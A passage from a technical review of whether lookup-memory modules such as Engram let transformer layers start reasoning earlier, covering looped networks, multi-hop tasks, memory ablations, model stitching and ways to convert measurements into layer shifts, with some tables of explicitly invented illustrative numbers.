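φ changed with the design. Giving the loop two parallel residual streams raised it to 0.65. Computing gradients only for the last few passes, a common shortcut, reduced it to 0.38 but still lowered the loss, because the saved compute allowed training on more tokens. The loss can therefore improve even when each added step contributes less. Unlike Saunshi and colleagues, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent differences on reasoning primitives or maths problems, but most of their training runs were far smaller.

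At equal training compute, their looped networks generally did worse than ordinary ones. *SMELT* (2026) found the opposite when it also kept the total number of parameters equal, so that the looped networks did not lose capacity by sharing layers. In a series of networks at one size, the best ordinary network had 12 layers. The best looped network also had 12 layers, looped so that it executed 18, and it did best on all three measures. Ordinary networks with more than 12 layers had a higher loss, so no ordinary network in the series could match the looped one, and adding layers could not reproduce its gain.

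*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) compares looped networks that have a memory with a deeper network. The memory is a bank of learned vectors that the network searches using its hidden states. The looped networks have 12 layers, each of which can run up to three times. The deeper network has 36 layers and uses about the same compute.

| Network | Common-sense accuracy | Maths text, bits per byte (lower is better) |
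|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 0.477 | 2.163 |
| 12 layers with loops | 0.501 | 1.687 |
| 12 layers with loops and memory | 0.511 | 1.616 |
| 36 layers | 0.523 | 1.801 |

The looped network with memory beat the 36-layer network at predicting maths text but not on common sense. The table gives its results with the best of three starting values for the memory's gates. With the other two, common-sense accuracy was 0.472 and 0.481, lower than with loops alone. Every network with a memory also had loops, so the experiment can't show how many layers the memory alone would be worth. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully worked out how loops and memory trade off against depth.

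After training, the later layers drew on the memory more than the early ones. This fits better with *FactorEngram*, which favors the middle layers, than with Engram, which favors layer 2. However, the network searches this memory with its hidden states, so the memory could also work better in later layers because those states contain more context.

### Tasks that need more steps

General benchmarks mix knowledge, language skill and reasoning. A more specific test is to increase the number of dependent steps in a task while keeping everything else the same. If a lookup frees layers, the network should handle longer chains of steps.

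Saunshi and colleagues used a task of this kind, called p-hop induction. The input is a sequence of 256 letters drawn from an alphabet of four. The network must find the previous occurrence of the last letter, move to the letter that follows it, and repeat this p times. Random guessing is correct 25% of the time.

| Network | 16 hops | 32 hops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 2 layers | 68.8% | 59.4% |
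| 3 layers | 97.2% | 73.0% |
| 6 layers | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 1 layer run six times | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Here the number of serial steps matters far more than the number of parameters. Six layers are enough for 32 hops, so the network must be joining partial chains together rather than making one hop per layer. A study of freed depth therefore needs baselines of several depths to show how many more hops an extra layer allows.

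An ordinary network may also fail to learn a task even when it has enough layers to do it. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), looped networks learned to follow chains through a permutation, a rule that sends each item to another item. Ordinary networks that ran the same number of layers did not, even with eight times the parameters. The same difficulty would apply to the layers Engram frees, because the network has to learn to use them during training.

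Factual questions with several steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, are closer to what language models do in practice. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) traced such questions through the layers and found that models complete the second step in the middle-to-upper layers. Models may fail if the first step finishes too late, because the remaining layers may no longer hold the fact that the second step needs.

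An earlier first step should help with some of those failures but not all. The researchers could read the correct answer from a hidden state at the question's last token for 71–86% of the questions the models answered correctly, but also for 33–65% of those they got wrong. Where the answer was readable but the model got the question wrong, the model had computed the answer and then failed to output it, so the second step had not come too late.

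Recent models still have this weakness when they answer without writing out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on chains of facts that they knew individually. From memory, the models correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with other chains, all three scored at least 94% on questions with up to three steps. This is probably because attention can reach a fact in the prompt from any layer, while a fact stored in the weights is available only in the layers that hold it.

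A simple model shows what a head start would change. Let a be the layer at which the network has identified the first name, c the number of layers each step takes, and m the last layer that can still contribute to the answer. Then

number of steps possible = (m − a) / c, rounded down

Suppose that m is 28, c is 6, and the baseline identifies the name at layer 9. The baseline can then complete three steps. If a memory lookup identifies the name at layer 3, the network with the memory can complete four. The memory's advantage should appear mainly on four-step questions, because both networks can answer shorter ones and neither can answer longer ones. If the memory only supplied more facts, it would also help on one-step questions.

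Engram's published results don't separate these cases. Engram is better than the baseline at tracing variables through long texts. Even a checkpoint from 41,000 training steps, with a higher loss than the finished baseline, scored 83.2 against the baseline's 77.0. But Cheng and colleagues don't break the score down by chain length, and freeing attention for distant text would also raise it.

*User as Engram* tested two-step questions using facts written into the table after training. One pair was "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", followed by a question about where the doctor works. The model recalled single facts 99.2% of the time. It answered 90.6% of two-step questions correctly when the question ended in the same words as the second fact, because those words triggered the lookup. When it had to connect the facts itself, it answered 12.9% correctly. The developers also report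 that a small Engram model's predictions settled earlier than those of a similar model without the memory, so early settling doesn't guarantee that a model can chain facts from its table. The experiment still doesn't rule out freed depth, because the facts entered at a later module and the network had never been trained to use them in a chain.

Writing out the steps avoids the problem. *EngramEdit* (2026) changed facts in an Engram memory and tested the model on 3,000 questions that took two to four steps. Asking for step-by-step reasoning substantially improved accuracy for each number of steps, while three other editing methods became less accurate. Once the model writes "Patel", the name is part of the recent text, and the model can use it to look up the table. Each written step also gives the model another full pass through its layers, so a test of freed depth has to forbid written reasoning.

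A better test would use chains of made-up facts about familiar names, such as "the Princess of Wales reports to Alexander the Great". Engram's table can help identify each name, but it can't contain the answer. A second set would use the same chains with invented names, which the table hasn't learned. If Engram outperformed the baseline at the chain lengths where the baseline begins to fail, and only with familiar names, faster phrase recognition would be the most likely cause. Running ordinary baselines with a few more layers on the same questions would then show how many extra layers produce the same improvement.

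## Altering the module and transplanting layers

To test whether a network's later layers rely on what the memory supplies, researchers can change the memory's output and see how the predictions change. They can also move hidden states from one network into another and see whether the second can continue from them.

### Switching off a trained memory

Cheng and colleagues set the output of Engram's tables to zero in a trained model and left everything else unchanged. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept between 29% (on TriviaQA) and 44% of its original score. On reading comprehension, where the question comes with a text, it kept 81 to 93%. They conclude that the tables hold most of the model's factual knowledge, while reading comprehension relies mainly on attention.

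The tests account for part of this contrast. TriviaQA requires free-form answers, so a score can fall almost to zero. C3, the reading test with 93%, is multiple choice, so a model that understood nothing would still guess some answers correctly.

Cheng and colleagues also warn that removing the memory's vectors creates a mismatch with training. The later layers learned to work with hidden states that include these vectors, so without them the layers can fail for reasons unrelated to what the vectors contained. Cheng and colleagues expect this to distort results most on tasks that mix several abilities, so they concentrate on factual knowledge and reading comprehension. The depth explanation has to account for reasoning, and reasoning tests do mix several abilities.

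The drop in score when the memory is switched off can be a misleading measure of how much the model gains by having one. If the test used Engram-27B, keeping 29% of its TriviaQA score of 50.7 leaves about 15, a drop of about 36 points. MoE-27B, which never had a memory, scores 48.8, so training with the memory raised the score by only 1.9 points. The drop shows where the model keeps its facts, and Engram-27B probably put facts in its table that MoE-27B had to store in its experts.

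The same problem affects any attempt to test depth this way. If reasoning scores collapsed without the memory, the later layers might have lost their head start, but they might also have lost facts they needed or failed on unfamiliar inputs. A small drop would be easier to interpret, because it would mean the trained network's reasoning doesn't depend much on the lookup. The test would be more useful if researchers replaced each memory vector with the average vector instead of zero, which would disturb the later layers less. They could also switch off only the module at layer 2, since the one at layer 15 comes too late to free any early layers.

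*Let the Gate Decide* repeated the basic test on two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar memory in its second layer.

| Test | DeepSeek, normal | DeepSeek, tables at zero | Qwen, normal | Qwen, tables at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (rare entities) | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| NQ-open (factual questions) | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
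| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

The DeepSeek model kept 83% of its TriviaQA score, far more than the 29% in the original study, but only 30% of its PopQA score. Its much larger backbone may store common facts while the table stores rare ones. All four tests measure knowledge, so they add no evidence about reasoning.

The gates in the DeepSeek model fit this pattern. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one stream's gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". *Let the Gate Decide* also estimated each lookup's contribution from the size of the gates and of the retrieved vector. In ordinary English text, the top 10% of lookups accounted for 48% of the total contribution at the first module. About a third of the two-token lookups there retrieved table rows for very common word pairs, but these accounted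 for less than 5% of the contribution from two-token lookups. A small vector can still save a layer some work, but these figures suggest that any reduction in the early layers' work is concentrated on a minority of tokens, mostly in rarer phrases.

### Image generation with a random table

Wang, He and colleagues varied the gates, the lookups and the contents of the table separately in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (May 2026). Their model generates an image as a 16-by-16 grid of tokens, one at a time, from a vocabulary of 4,096. They added Engram modules to four of its 24 layers, and each module looked up the last two and the last three tokens. They measured quality mainly by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better results.

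No version with Engram beat the plain network at the same total number of parameters. The plain network had an FID of 2.02, and the most closely examined Engram version had 2.43. That version had narrower hidden states, with 640 numbers instead of 768, to make room for the table's parameters.

They then fixed all the gates of the trained model at one value and generated 10,000 images for each setting. (FID comes out higher on small samples, so these figures are comparable only with each other.)

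| Gate | FID |
|---|---|
| 0 | 115.09 |
| 0.10 | 4.49 |
| 0.25 | 4.52 |
| As learned | 4.89 |
| 0.50 | 4.92 |
| 0.75 | 6.30 |
| 1 | 6.53 |

Image generation collapsed with the gate at 0, so the trained network clearly depends on the module. But a constant gate of 0.10 did slightly better than the learned one, so varying the gate by token brought no measurable benefit. Wang and colleagues add that a genuine retrieval system should improve with more weight on its memory. This argument is less convincing, because the later layers were trained with a certain amount of memory in their input, and a much larger amount could disturb them whatever the table contained.

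Next, they computed the table addresses from a different image's tokens, while the rest of the network still received the correct tokens. For comparison, they also sent every lookup to the same row, and filled the trained model's table with random numbers. The table below compares the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones.

| Change to the lookup | KL from normal prediction | Overlap of the top five tokens |
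|---|---|---|
| Tokens from an image of the same class | 0.215 | 63% |
| Tokens from an image of another class | 0.216 | 63% |
| Tokens from a random image | 0.321 | 61% |
| Same row for every lookup | 2.27 | 19% |
| Random numbers in the table | 4.03 | 1% |

Substituting an image of the same class worked no better than substituting one of another class. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the module does not retrieve content that suits the image. The result rules out content specific to a class, such as dogs or volcanoes. But Engram is supposed to store *local* patterns, and another image's tokens give the wrong local pattern whatever its class. All three substitutions replaced more than a third of the top five tokens, so the choice of row affects the prediction.

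The most informative experiment was to train a new model from scratch with a table of random numbers that stayed fixed during training. This model's FID was 2.527, worse than the 2.426 of the model with a learned table, but its Inception Score, another quality measure, was better (285 against 259).

A random table still indicates which tokens came last, and the module's trained matrices can make part of that signal useful. They can't fully make up for the table's missing contents, because the value matrix takes 512 numbers as input and so can't assign an arbitrary vector to each of thousands of patterns. Most of the module's effect in this network therefore seems to come from the added pathway, which provides an extra signal about recent tokens through its own matrices and gates.

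Inserting random numbers after training ruined the predictions. When they were present from the start, the network could adapt to them, and FID rose by 0.10. This is the clearest demonstration that removing or damaging a part after training can greatly overstate what the network gains from it.

Wang and colleagues say that most of Engram's benefit comes from the pathway. But the plain network did better than both versions, so there may be no benefit. They don't report results for a network of width 640 without the module, which would show whether the pathway helps at all.

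The result may not carry over to text. Two or three neighbouring patches of an image don't identify anything as specific as "Princess of Wales", and image quality doesn't depend on recalling a fact about what the patches show. FID summarises thousands of images, so it can also miss errors in individual details. The model was small and had no mixture of experts, a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

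### Contents and pathway in text

In language models, the contents seem to matter more. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, trained small models on Polish texts printed before 1918. The memory module, Chorus, looks up two- and three-token phrases and adds the result to the input and to the values that attention reads. Kocur trained a 47-million-parameter network without the module, with the full module, and with the module minus its phrase tables. The next table gives the reduction in loss in nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

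| Learning rate | Whole module | Without phrase tables | Added by phrase tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting value | 0.077 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| After tuning | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.038 |

The phrase tables accounted for only half of the gain before tuning, because the rest of the module was partly making up for a poor learning rate. After tuning, they accounted for about three quarters. The remaining quarter is not all due to the pathway, since the version without phrase tables still had a table of single tokens. The change after tuning shows that poor training settings for the baseline can distort a comparison of pathway and contents. The image study doesn't report tuning those settings separately for each network.

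*Memory Grafting* changed the table's contents while keeping the pathway nearly the same. Its smaller models, with 0.92 billion trainable parameters, used frozen tables built from three different language models. Their average benchmark scores were 45.8, 46.4 and 47.0, compared with 45.0 for a learned Engram table and 45.6 for the baseline. The choice of source model made a difference of 1.2 points, but much of that came from BoolQ, a yes-or-no test on which the five models scored from 47 to 58. Without BoolQ, the difference shrinks to 0.7 points, and the learned Engram table beats the baseline. A frozen random table in the same network would have been a useful lower reference point.

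Whether a memory helps also depends on the input. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added Engram-style memories to two already trained Qwen models and tested them on biology and chemistry problems, grouped by how the models had performed without the memory. Two groups based on the consistency of the models' answers gained 2.1 and 1.8 points in biology, but the corresponding groups lost 4.5 and 3.8 points in chemistry. Chemistry problems where the model had made reasoning errors gained 4.7 points. That gain is hard to interpret because scores on problems selected for errors tend to rise on any second attempt.

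The best position for the memory also varied by task. It was layers 27 and 28 for finding errors in laboratory protocols and layers 15 and 16 for answering questions about them. Putting a protocol's steps in order worked best with no memory, although a memory did improve ordering in the other Qwen model. The benefit of a memory as late as layer 27 can't come from freeing early layers. These memories were added to networks already trained without them, so the results are a poor guide to a memory trained from the start.

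### The closed gates of Metis-1.6

A network may not use a memory even when the two are trained together from the start. *Think Twice* reports that the Metis-1.6 models, built by a single researcher, ended up making almost no use of theirs. The larger model, Logos, has 10.2 billion parameters in 20 layers and runs the whole stack twice for each token. Its memory had another 1.77 billion parameters and fed into the third and sixth layers. After the model had trained on 805 billion tokens, the average gate value at each of these layers was between 0.0001 and 0.0031.

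Deleting the table from the released version of Logos slightly lowered its loss on held-out text, from 1.1844 to 1.1838 nats. In a version with further reinforcement learning, the loss rose by 0.0001. The model's top guess changed at only about 2% of positions. If removal had done harm, the mismatch with training could have been the cause, but because it did none, the later layers clearly don't need the memory.

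The developer's main explanation is that the memory duplicated the convolutions in the first two layers, which both use Mamba-2, a recurrent design. *Think Twice* also cites hash collisions in the memory's tables, which had about 1.7 million rows each. But Engram-27B relied heavily on its memory, and its tables aren't much bigger, at roughly 2.3 million rows, so collisions alone can't be the explanation.

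The gates offer another possible reason. In Metis-1.6, the gate for each stream was

g = σ( h · w / √d + b )

where h is the hidden state and d its length, and training sets the vector w and the number b. Nothing in this formula depends on the vector that the table returns. Engram's gate compares the hidden state with a key made from that vector, so it can admit a good match and suppress a bad one in the same context. The Metis gate has to treat both alike. If lookups are often noisy, lowering b is an easy way to reduce the damage, but it shuts out the useful lookups too.

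Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may be a counterexample to the explanation based on convolutions. Its memory sits just before a Gated DeltaNet layer, another recurrent design that normally includes short convolutions. If its first layer is also a Gated DeltaNet layer, the model used its memory despite having early convolutions.

The optimiser the developer chose for Metis-1.6 never ran, and the attention layers were trained with a different method from the one intended. *Think Twice* makes all its conclusions about architecture conditional on these training problems. It reports no version without the early convolutions or with Engram's type of gate, so the cause is still undetermined.

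### Sending layer 5 into layer 13

The experiments so far test whether a network uses its memory. Researchers could test whether layer 5 of Engram-27B does the work of layer 12 of MoE-27B by putting it in layer 12's place. In this method, called stitching, they run a text through the early layers of one network, convert the hidden states with a small trained map, and feed them into the later layers of another. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

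Lenc and Vedaldi proposed a version of model stitching in 2015, according to *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025). In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it into a general tool in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, and Csiszárik and colleagues also studied it. Bansal and colleagues measured the stitching penalty, which is how much worse the combined network performs than the network that supplied the later layers.

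For Engram, the combined network would be

text → Engram layers 1–5 → map → MoE layers 13–30 → prediction

It has 23 layers and skips layers 6 to 12 of MoE-27B. If it predicted almost as well as the complete MoE-27B, Engram's first five layers would have done enough to make those seven unnecessary. To interpret its loss, researchers would also have to send MoE-27B's own layer 5 and layer 12 into layer 13 through maps of the same kind. Layer 5 shows how much the network loses by skipping seven layers without a memory, and layer 12 shows the best result to expect. With invented losses, the comparison might look like this:

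| Source of the states sent to MoE layer 13 | Loss |
|---|---|
| MoE layer 5 | 2.40 |
| MoE layer 8 | 1.93 |
| MoE layer 9 | 1.84 |
| MoE layer 12 | 1.64 |
| Engram layer 5 | 1.90 |

Engram's layer 5 closes (2.40 − 1.90) / (2.40 − 1.64), or about 66%, of the loss gap between MoE layers 5 and 12. Its loss is what would be expected from a MoE layer at a depth of about 8.3. By this measure, the shift would be 3.3 layers, less than half the shift estimated with CKA.

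Unlike a similarity score, this test requires the later layers to compute with the transplanted states. It also isolates the effect of the early memory, because the combined network excludes Engram's second module, at layer 15. The CKA result came only from the ends of names, so researchers should report the loss at those positions separately from the loss elsewhere.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* proves that kernel alignment, the kind of similarity CKA measures, can bound the error after stitching. A high CKA score is therefore a reason to expect the transplant to work, but it can't replace the experiment because such scores have general weaknesses.

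### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that the method can succeed between layers that should not correspond. In small image classifiers, they sent states from a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another, and the combined network reached high accuracy. They suspect that the map's output differs from the states the receiving layer normally receives. The map may find other states that happen to lead to similar outputs.

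Success at one receiving layer doesn't establish which layer of MoE-27B the sending layer corresponds to. Engram's layer 5 might work at layer 13 of MoE-27B and equally well at layer 9 or layer 18, so researchers would have to try every receiving layer and repeat the comparison with MoE-27B's own layers each time. The proposed transplant, from an early layer to a late one, is at least harder than the reverse, because it leaves fewer layers to finish the computation. A late state sent to an early layer may already contain the answer, so the layers that receive it need only pass it on.

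A second objection is that stitching can succeed between networks that rely on different features, as Smith, Mannering and Marcu found in 2025. In an invented example, one classifier recognises fruit by colour and another by shape. A map could learn to turn the first network's signal for "yellow" into the second's signal for "long and curved", and the combined network would label bananas correctly. So even a successful Engram transplant would show only that layer 5 supplies enough for the later layers to work with, not that its state contains the same information as layer 12 of MoE-27B.

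Another weakness with language models is that a map trained on next-token errors could, like the table, learn to write a prediction straight into the residual stream, and the receiving layers would only carry it upwards. The tuned lens can be used to check for this because it predicts from layer 5 with a trained map and no further layers. If the combined network predicted no better than the tuned lens, layers 13 to 30 would have contributed nothing.

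### Limiting the map

The map should convert between formats without performing any of the missing layers' computation. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires the map to be flexible enough for non-trivial conversions, but not to give the combined network more capacity than its two parts have together. Bansal and colleagues likewise used maps with very low capacity.

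In the Engram test, a linear map that processes each token separately would be a sensible choice, because it can't move information between tokens and so can't assemble a phrase by itself. Its size still matters, since the four residual streams hold 10,240 numbers per token and a full matrix from one network's streams to the other's would have about 105 million entries. One matrix shared by all four streams, plus 16 weights for mixing them, would have about 6.6 million. Training the map on one set of names and testing it on another would show whether it had memorised particular phrases.

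What the map learns also depends on its training target. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares two methods. Task loss matching trains the map to make the combined network perform well. This suits the question of whether the later layers *can* use the states, but it also encourages the shortcuts that Hernandez and colleagues suspected. Direct matching trains the map to reproduce the receiving network's own states. For the Engram test, with T as the map, it would minimise the average over all tokens of

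‖ T(h from Engram layer 5) − h from MoE layer 12 ‖²

In direct matching, the next token is never the map's target, so training doesn't reward the map for writing predictions. But the error depends mostly on directions of large variation, so the map may neglect small differences that later layers need. Researchers should therefore try both direct matching and task loss matching. Success with direct matching would be good evidence that Engram's layer 5 contains what layer 13 normally receives. If only task loss matching succeeded, the map might have found a substitute for that input.

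To separate the table's effect from that of the layers around it, researchers could run another control that sends only the token's input vector and the memory vector through the map, without Engram's layers 1 to 5. If layer 13 did as well with these, the head start would come directly from the table, and the first five layers would have added little to it.

No published study appears to have stitched a network with a lookup memory into its baseline. The closest work is by Csordás and colleagues, who fitted linear maps between two Qwen models and measured how accurately the maps reconstructed hidden states, not how well later layers worked with the reconstructed states. Stitching would take little compute compared with training the networks, since only the map has to be trained. It requires a matched pair of networks, one with the memory and one without, but a pair as small as Cheng and colleagues'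 12-layer models would be enough for a first attempt.

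## Combining the measurements

Prediction curves, probes and similarity matrices can each match a layer of the modified network to a depth in the baseline, but their raw results are in different units. For example, *User as Engram* reports that divergence at layer 3 of a small Engram model was 3.66 lower than in a similar model without the memory. Comparing that difference with a probe accuracy or a CKA score requires first converting all three into layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, names incompatible metrics and missing baselines as persistent problems.

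### Converting each result into layers

Researchers can convert divergence to a matched depth in the same way as probe accuracy, by finding the layer where the baseline reaches the same score. CKA already gives a matched depth. The table shows an invented example with a 30-layer baseline and a 30-layer network that has one memory, at layer 2.

| Measurement | Layer of memory network | Matching baseline depth | Shift | 95% interval |
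|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the final prediction | 5 | 9 | +4 | +2 to +6 |
| Probe for an entity's identity | 5 | 10 | +5 | +4 to +6 |
| Probe for a two-step fact | 14 | 15 | +1 | −1 to +3 |
| CKA | 5 | 12 | +7 | +3 to +10 |

The two-step probe must use a layer above layer 5, because neither network has computed the answer by then. Suppose also that a 29-layer version of the memory network reaches the same loss as the 30-layer baseline, so one layer can be removed. This result is also measured in layers, but it describes the whole network's performance, not the position of one layer.

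The intervals should reflect variation across both training runs and texts. With three random seeds for each design, researchers can compute the shift for all nine pairs of a memory network and a baseline. They then resample the seeds and whole documents with replacement a thousand times, redo the entire calculation each time, and report the middle 95% of the results. Resampling single tokens would make the interval too narrow, because tokens from the same document tend to be alike. The nine pairs come from only six training runs, so the interval is still rough. Researchers should also subtract any average shift between baselines trained from different seeds.

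How precise a shift can be depends on the slope of the baseline's curve:

error in shift ≈ error in score / change in baseline score per layer

An error of 0.2 in the divergence corresponds to an error of half a layer where the baseline's curve falls by 0.4 per layer, but four layers where it falls by 0.05 per layer.

Analysis choices add another kind of uncertainty. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) repeated a search for the parts of GPT-2 small responsible for one behaviour, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published implementations. About half produced a conclusion, and 73.2% of pairs of those conclusions disagreed. A shift averaged over many tokens may be steadier, but this needs checking. For CKA, two ways of merging the residual streams, two estimators and three values of k make twelve combinations, all computable from the same saved hidden states. The range across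 these twelve should appear separately from the interval, because more seeds and texts wouldn't reduce that range.

### What the invented case would show

The results would support the conclusion that, at this size and amount of training, a linear probe can identify names about five layers earlier in the memory network, and that adding the memory lowers loss about as much as adding one layer. They would also show that the shift is smaller for two-step facts than for names, because the interval for two-step facts, −1 to +3 layers, excludes 5.

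These measurements wouldn't support the claim that the memory adds seven layers or frees five for reasoning. The two-step interval includes zero, so there is no clear sign that reasoning starts earlier. The four shifts average 4.25, but this number has no useful meaning because the shifts concern different information at different layers.

The finding that only one layer can be removed is consistent with the larger shifts, because layers that no longer have to assemble names may still perform other computations. Names are also a small part of most texts, and the loss is averaged over every token.

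### Why KL and CKA are not independent evidence

The three large shifts in the invented case all come from the same layer 5 hidden states. The Engram paper has a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues note that their CKA result agrees with the logit lens, and conclude that this agreement validates their hypothesis that the model is functionally equivalent to a deeper network.

The memory adds a vector to a hidden state, and both the lens scores and the dot products used in CKA are computed from the result. The added vector can therefore change both measurements before any later layer has processed it.

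Invented probabilities can illustrate how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose freed layers would always produce both results, while a memory that only writes information in early would produce each result half the time. If the results were independent, such a memory would produce both a quarter of the time, and seeing both would favour freed layers by 4 to 1. But suppose that when this memory's added vector lowers the divergence, it also shifts the CKA match nine times out of ten. The memory would then produce both results 45% of the time, and seeing both would favour freed layers by only 2.2 to 1. The lens result alone would give 2 to 1, so CKA adds very little.

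Agreement between the measurements makes some measurement errors less likely. CKA doesn't use the output head, so a poor fit between early layers and the head can't explain the shift in CKA. Near-ties between baseline layers can distort the soft alignment index but not the lens curve. However, the agreement can't distinguish freed layers from other explanations in which the early hidden states contain more information.

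Measurements that don't read those states are more useful for this. Zheng and colleagues made one such measurement by training a version of their network with a layer removed, but they too describe the combined lens and CKA results as an increase in effective depth. *User as Engram* treats its lens result alone as confirmation of the deepening effect.

Functional equivalence is also a claim about an intervention, because it implies that swapping one set of layers for another would preserve behaviour. The lens and CKA results are only observations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used Judea Pearl's ladder, which rises from observed associations to interventions and then to counterfactuals, to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the strength of the methods used. *Position* (2026), which audits ten interpretability papers, argues that researchers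 who make causal claims must disclose the assumptions that let their evidence identify a cause. For Engram, the main assumption is that only freed layers would produce both the lens and CKA results.

Adding interventions doesn't automatically settle the question. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that a component can affect behaviour, contain decodable information and have a reversible ablation effect without playing the role researchers assign to it. It recommends matched interventions that test the role itself.

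### Five explanations and what they predict

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise researchers to state what operation a component performs and derive predictions that competing accounts don't share. One of their examples comes from experiments on movement planning in mice. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant brain area on one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the planning period ended. This suggested that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

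At least five explanations could account for a layer shift in a network with a lookup memory:

- Layers freed: the lookup replaces phrase assembly, and the layers above it start later work sooner.
- Early guess: the table writes likely next tokens into the residual stream.
- Better training: the network is a better predictor in general, for reasons unrelated to lookup.
- Extra pathway: the added matrices, gates and signal about recent tokens help, whatever the table has learned.
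- Artefact: no layer has moved, and the method of measurement creates the shift.

Bold marks the cells that best separate an explanation from the others.

| Test | Layers freed | Early guess | Better training | Extra pathway | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction curve with tuned lens | Earlier | Earlier | Slightly earlier | Earlier | **No shift** |
| Same curve, tokens that phrase counts predict poorly | Earlier | **No shift** | Slightly earlier | Earlier | No shift |
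| Entity probe | Large shift | Small shift | Small shift | Large shift | No shift |
| Two-step probe | **Large shift** | No shift | Small shift | Unclear | No shift |
| CKA, corrected with second seed | Shift | Shift possible | Small shift | Shift possible | **No shift** |
| Checkpoints with equal loss | Shift remains | Shift remains | **Shift disappears** | Shift remains | Shift remains |
| Layers removable at equal loss | Several | Depends on loss gain | Depends on loss gain | Depends on loss gain | Unrelated to shift |
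| Longer chains of familiar names | **More steps** | No change | Small gain, also with invented names | Unclear | No change |
| Memory switched off after training | Worse | Worse | Little change | Worse | Unclear |
| Random table, frozen from the start | Shift shrinks | Shift disappears | Shift follows loss | **Shift remains** | Shift remains |
| Early state stitched into later baseline layers | Beats baseline's early state | **No better than tuned lens** | Slightly beats baseline's early state | Unclear | No better than baseline's early state |
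| Tokens split by gate | **Shift at high gates and at later tokens that use them** | Shift at high gates only | **Same shift everywhere** | Weak link to gate | No link to gate |
| Larger table | Shift grows, then levels off | Shift grows as loss falls | Shift follows loss | **Little change** | No change |

Switching the memory off is one of the least informative tests, because the network would get worse under three of the explanations. Counting removable layers is also a weak test, since any improvement in loss makes some layers removable. Several explanations can be partly true at once, so a study should estimate how much of the shift each one accounts for.

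In the invented case, the large entity shift counts against an early guess or better training, and the seed comparison counts against an artefact. The small two-step shift counts against freed layers, at least in the strong form where all later work moves to earlier layers along with the names. The results could still come from an extra pathway or from a weaker depth effect, in which names arrive early but later steps have to wait for something else. Training with a frozen random table would help to decide between these two explanations.

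For text, *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) gives some evidence against the pathway explanation. The study connected a frozen table from one language model to a new model of about 0.7 billion parameters, and compared a module with a maximum phrase length of seven with one that looked up only single tokens. Switching the single-token module on or off made little difference, and the training loss suggested that its extra parameters did harm. The added matrices and gates therefore didn't help on their own. But a single-token lookup carries no information about earlier tokens, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from a random table indexed by phrases.

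### Splitting tokens by gate

If lookup causes the shift, the shift should be largest where the gate lets in the most memory. Researchers can test this by calculating the shift separately for positions with high and low gate values, and measuring the baseline at the same positions.

The gate is rarely fully open or shut, so researchers would have to rank positions by the gate value multiplied by the size of the retrieved vector. A small group of top-ranked positions should be enough to show an effect. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, *Let the Gate Decide* found that the top 10% of lookups in ordinary English text accounted for 69% of the total contribution at the second module, an even stronger concentration than at the first.

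Gates also tend to be higher for rarer phrases. On PopQA questions, the rank correlation between gate and phrase frequency was −0.40 for two-token lookups at the first module. Rare names might shift more than common words between any two networks, so a simple split by gate could make an effect of rarity look like an effect of lookup.

Comparing the same phrase in different contexts avoids this problem. At the second module, the sum of the squared gates for "a good" was 57 times higher in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". The contrast is much weaker at the first module, the one that could free early layers. For a typical table row there, the sum was only about twice as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th, so the gate itself differed by a factor of about 1.4.

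A randomised test would give a stronger contrast. Researchers could choose half of the names in a text at random, replace the memory vector with an average vector at those names, and compare the shifts in the two groups. Random choice removes any systematic difference in phrase or context between the two groups, although the later layers would still receive input that differs from their training input.

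Measurements at later tokens help to distinguish a module that frees layers for other work from one that only supplies an early guess about the next word. A stored guess about the word after "Wales" would not make Diana's identity readable at an earlier layer when the model processes a distant "she". Researchers could rank later tokens by how strongly they attend, in the layers just above the memory, to positions where the memory's gate is high, and compare tokens at equal distances from the name.

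Metis-1.6 would make a good negative control, because *Think Twice* reports that its gates are nearly closed. Comparing it with the same model trained without a memory should give a shift close to zero. If the shift were +3, the cause would have to be the seed, the method or some lasting effect the memory had early in training.

### Varying the size of the table

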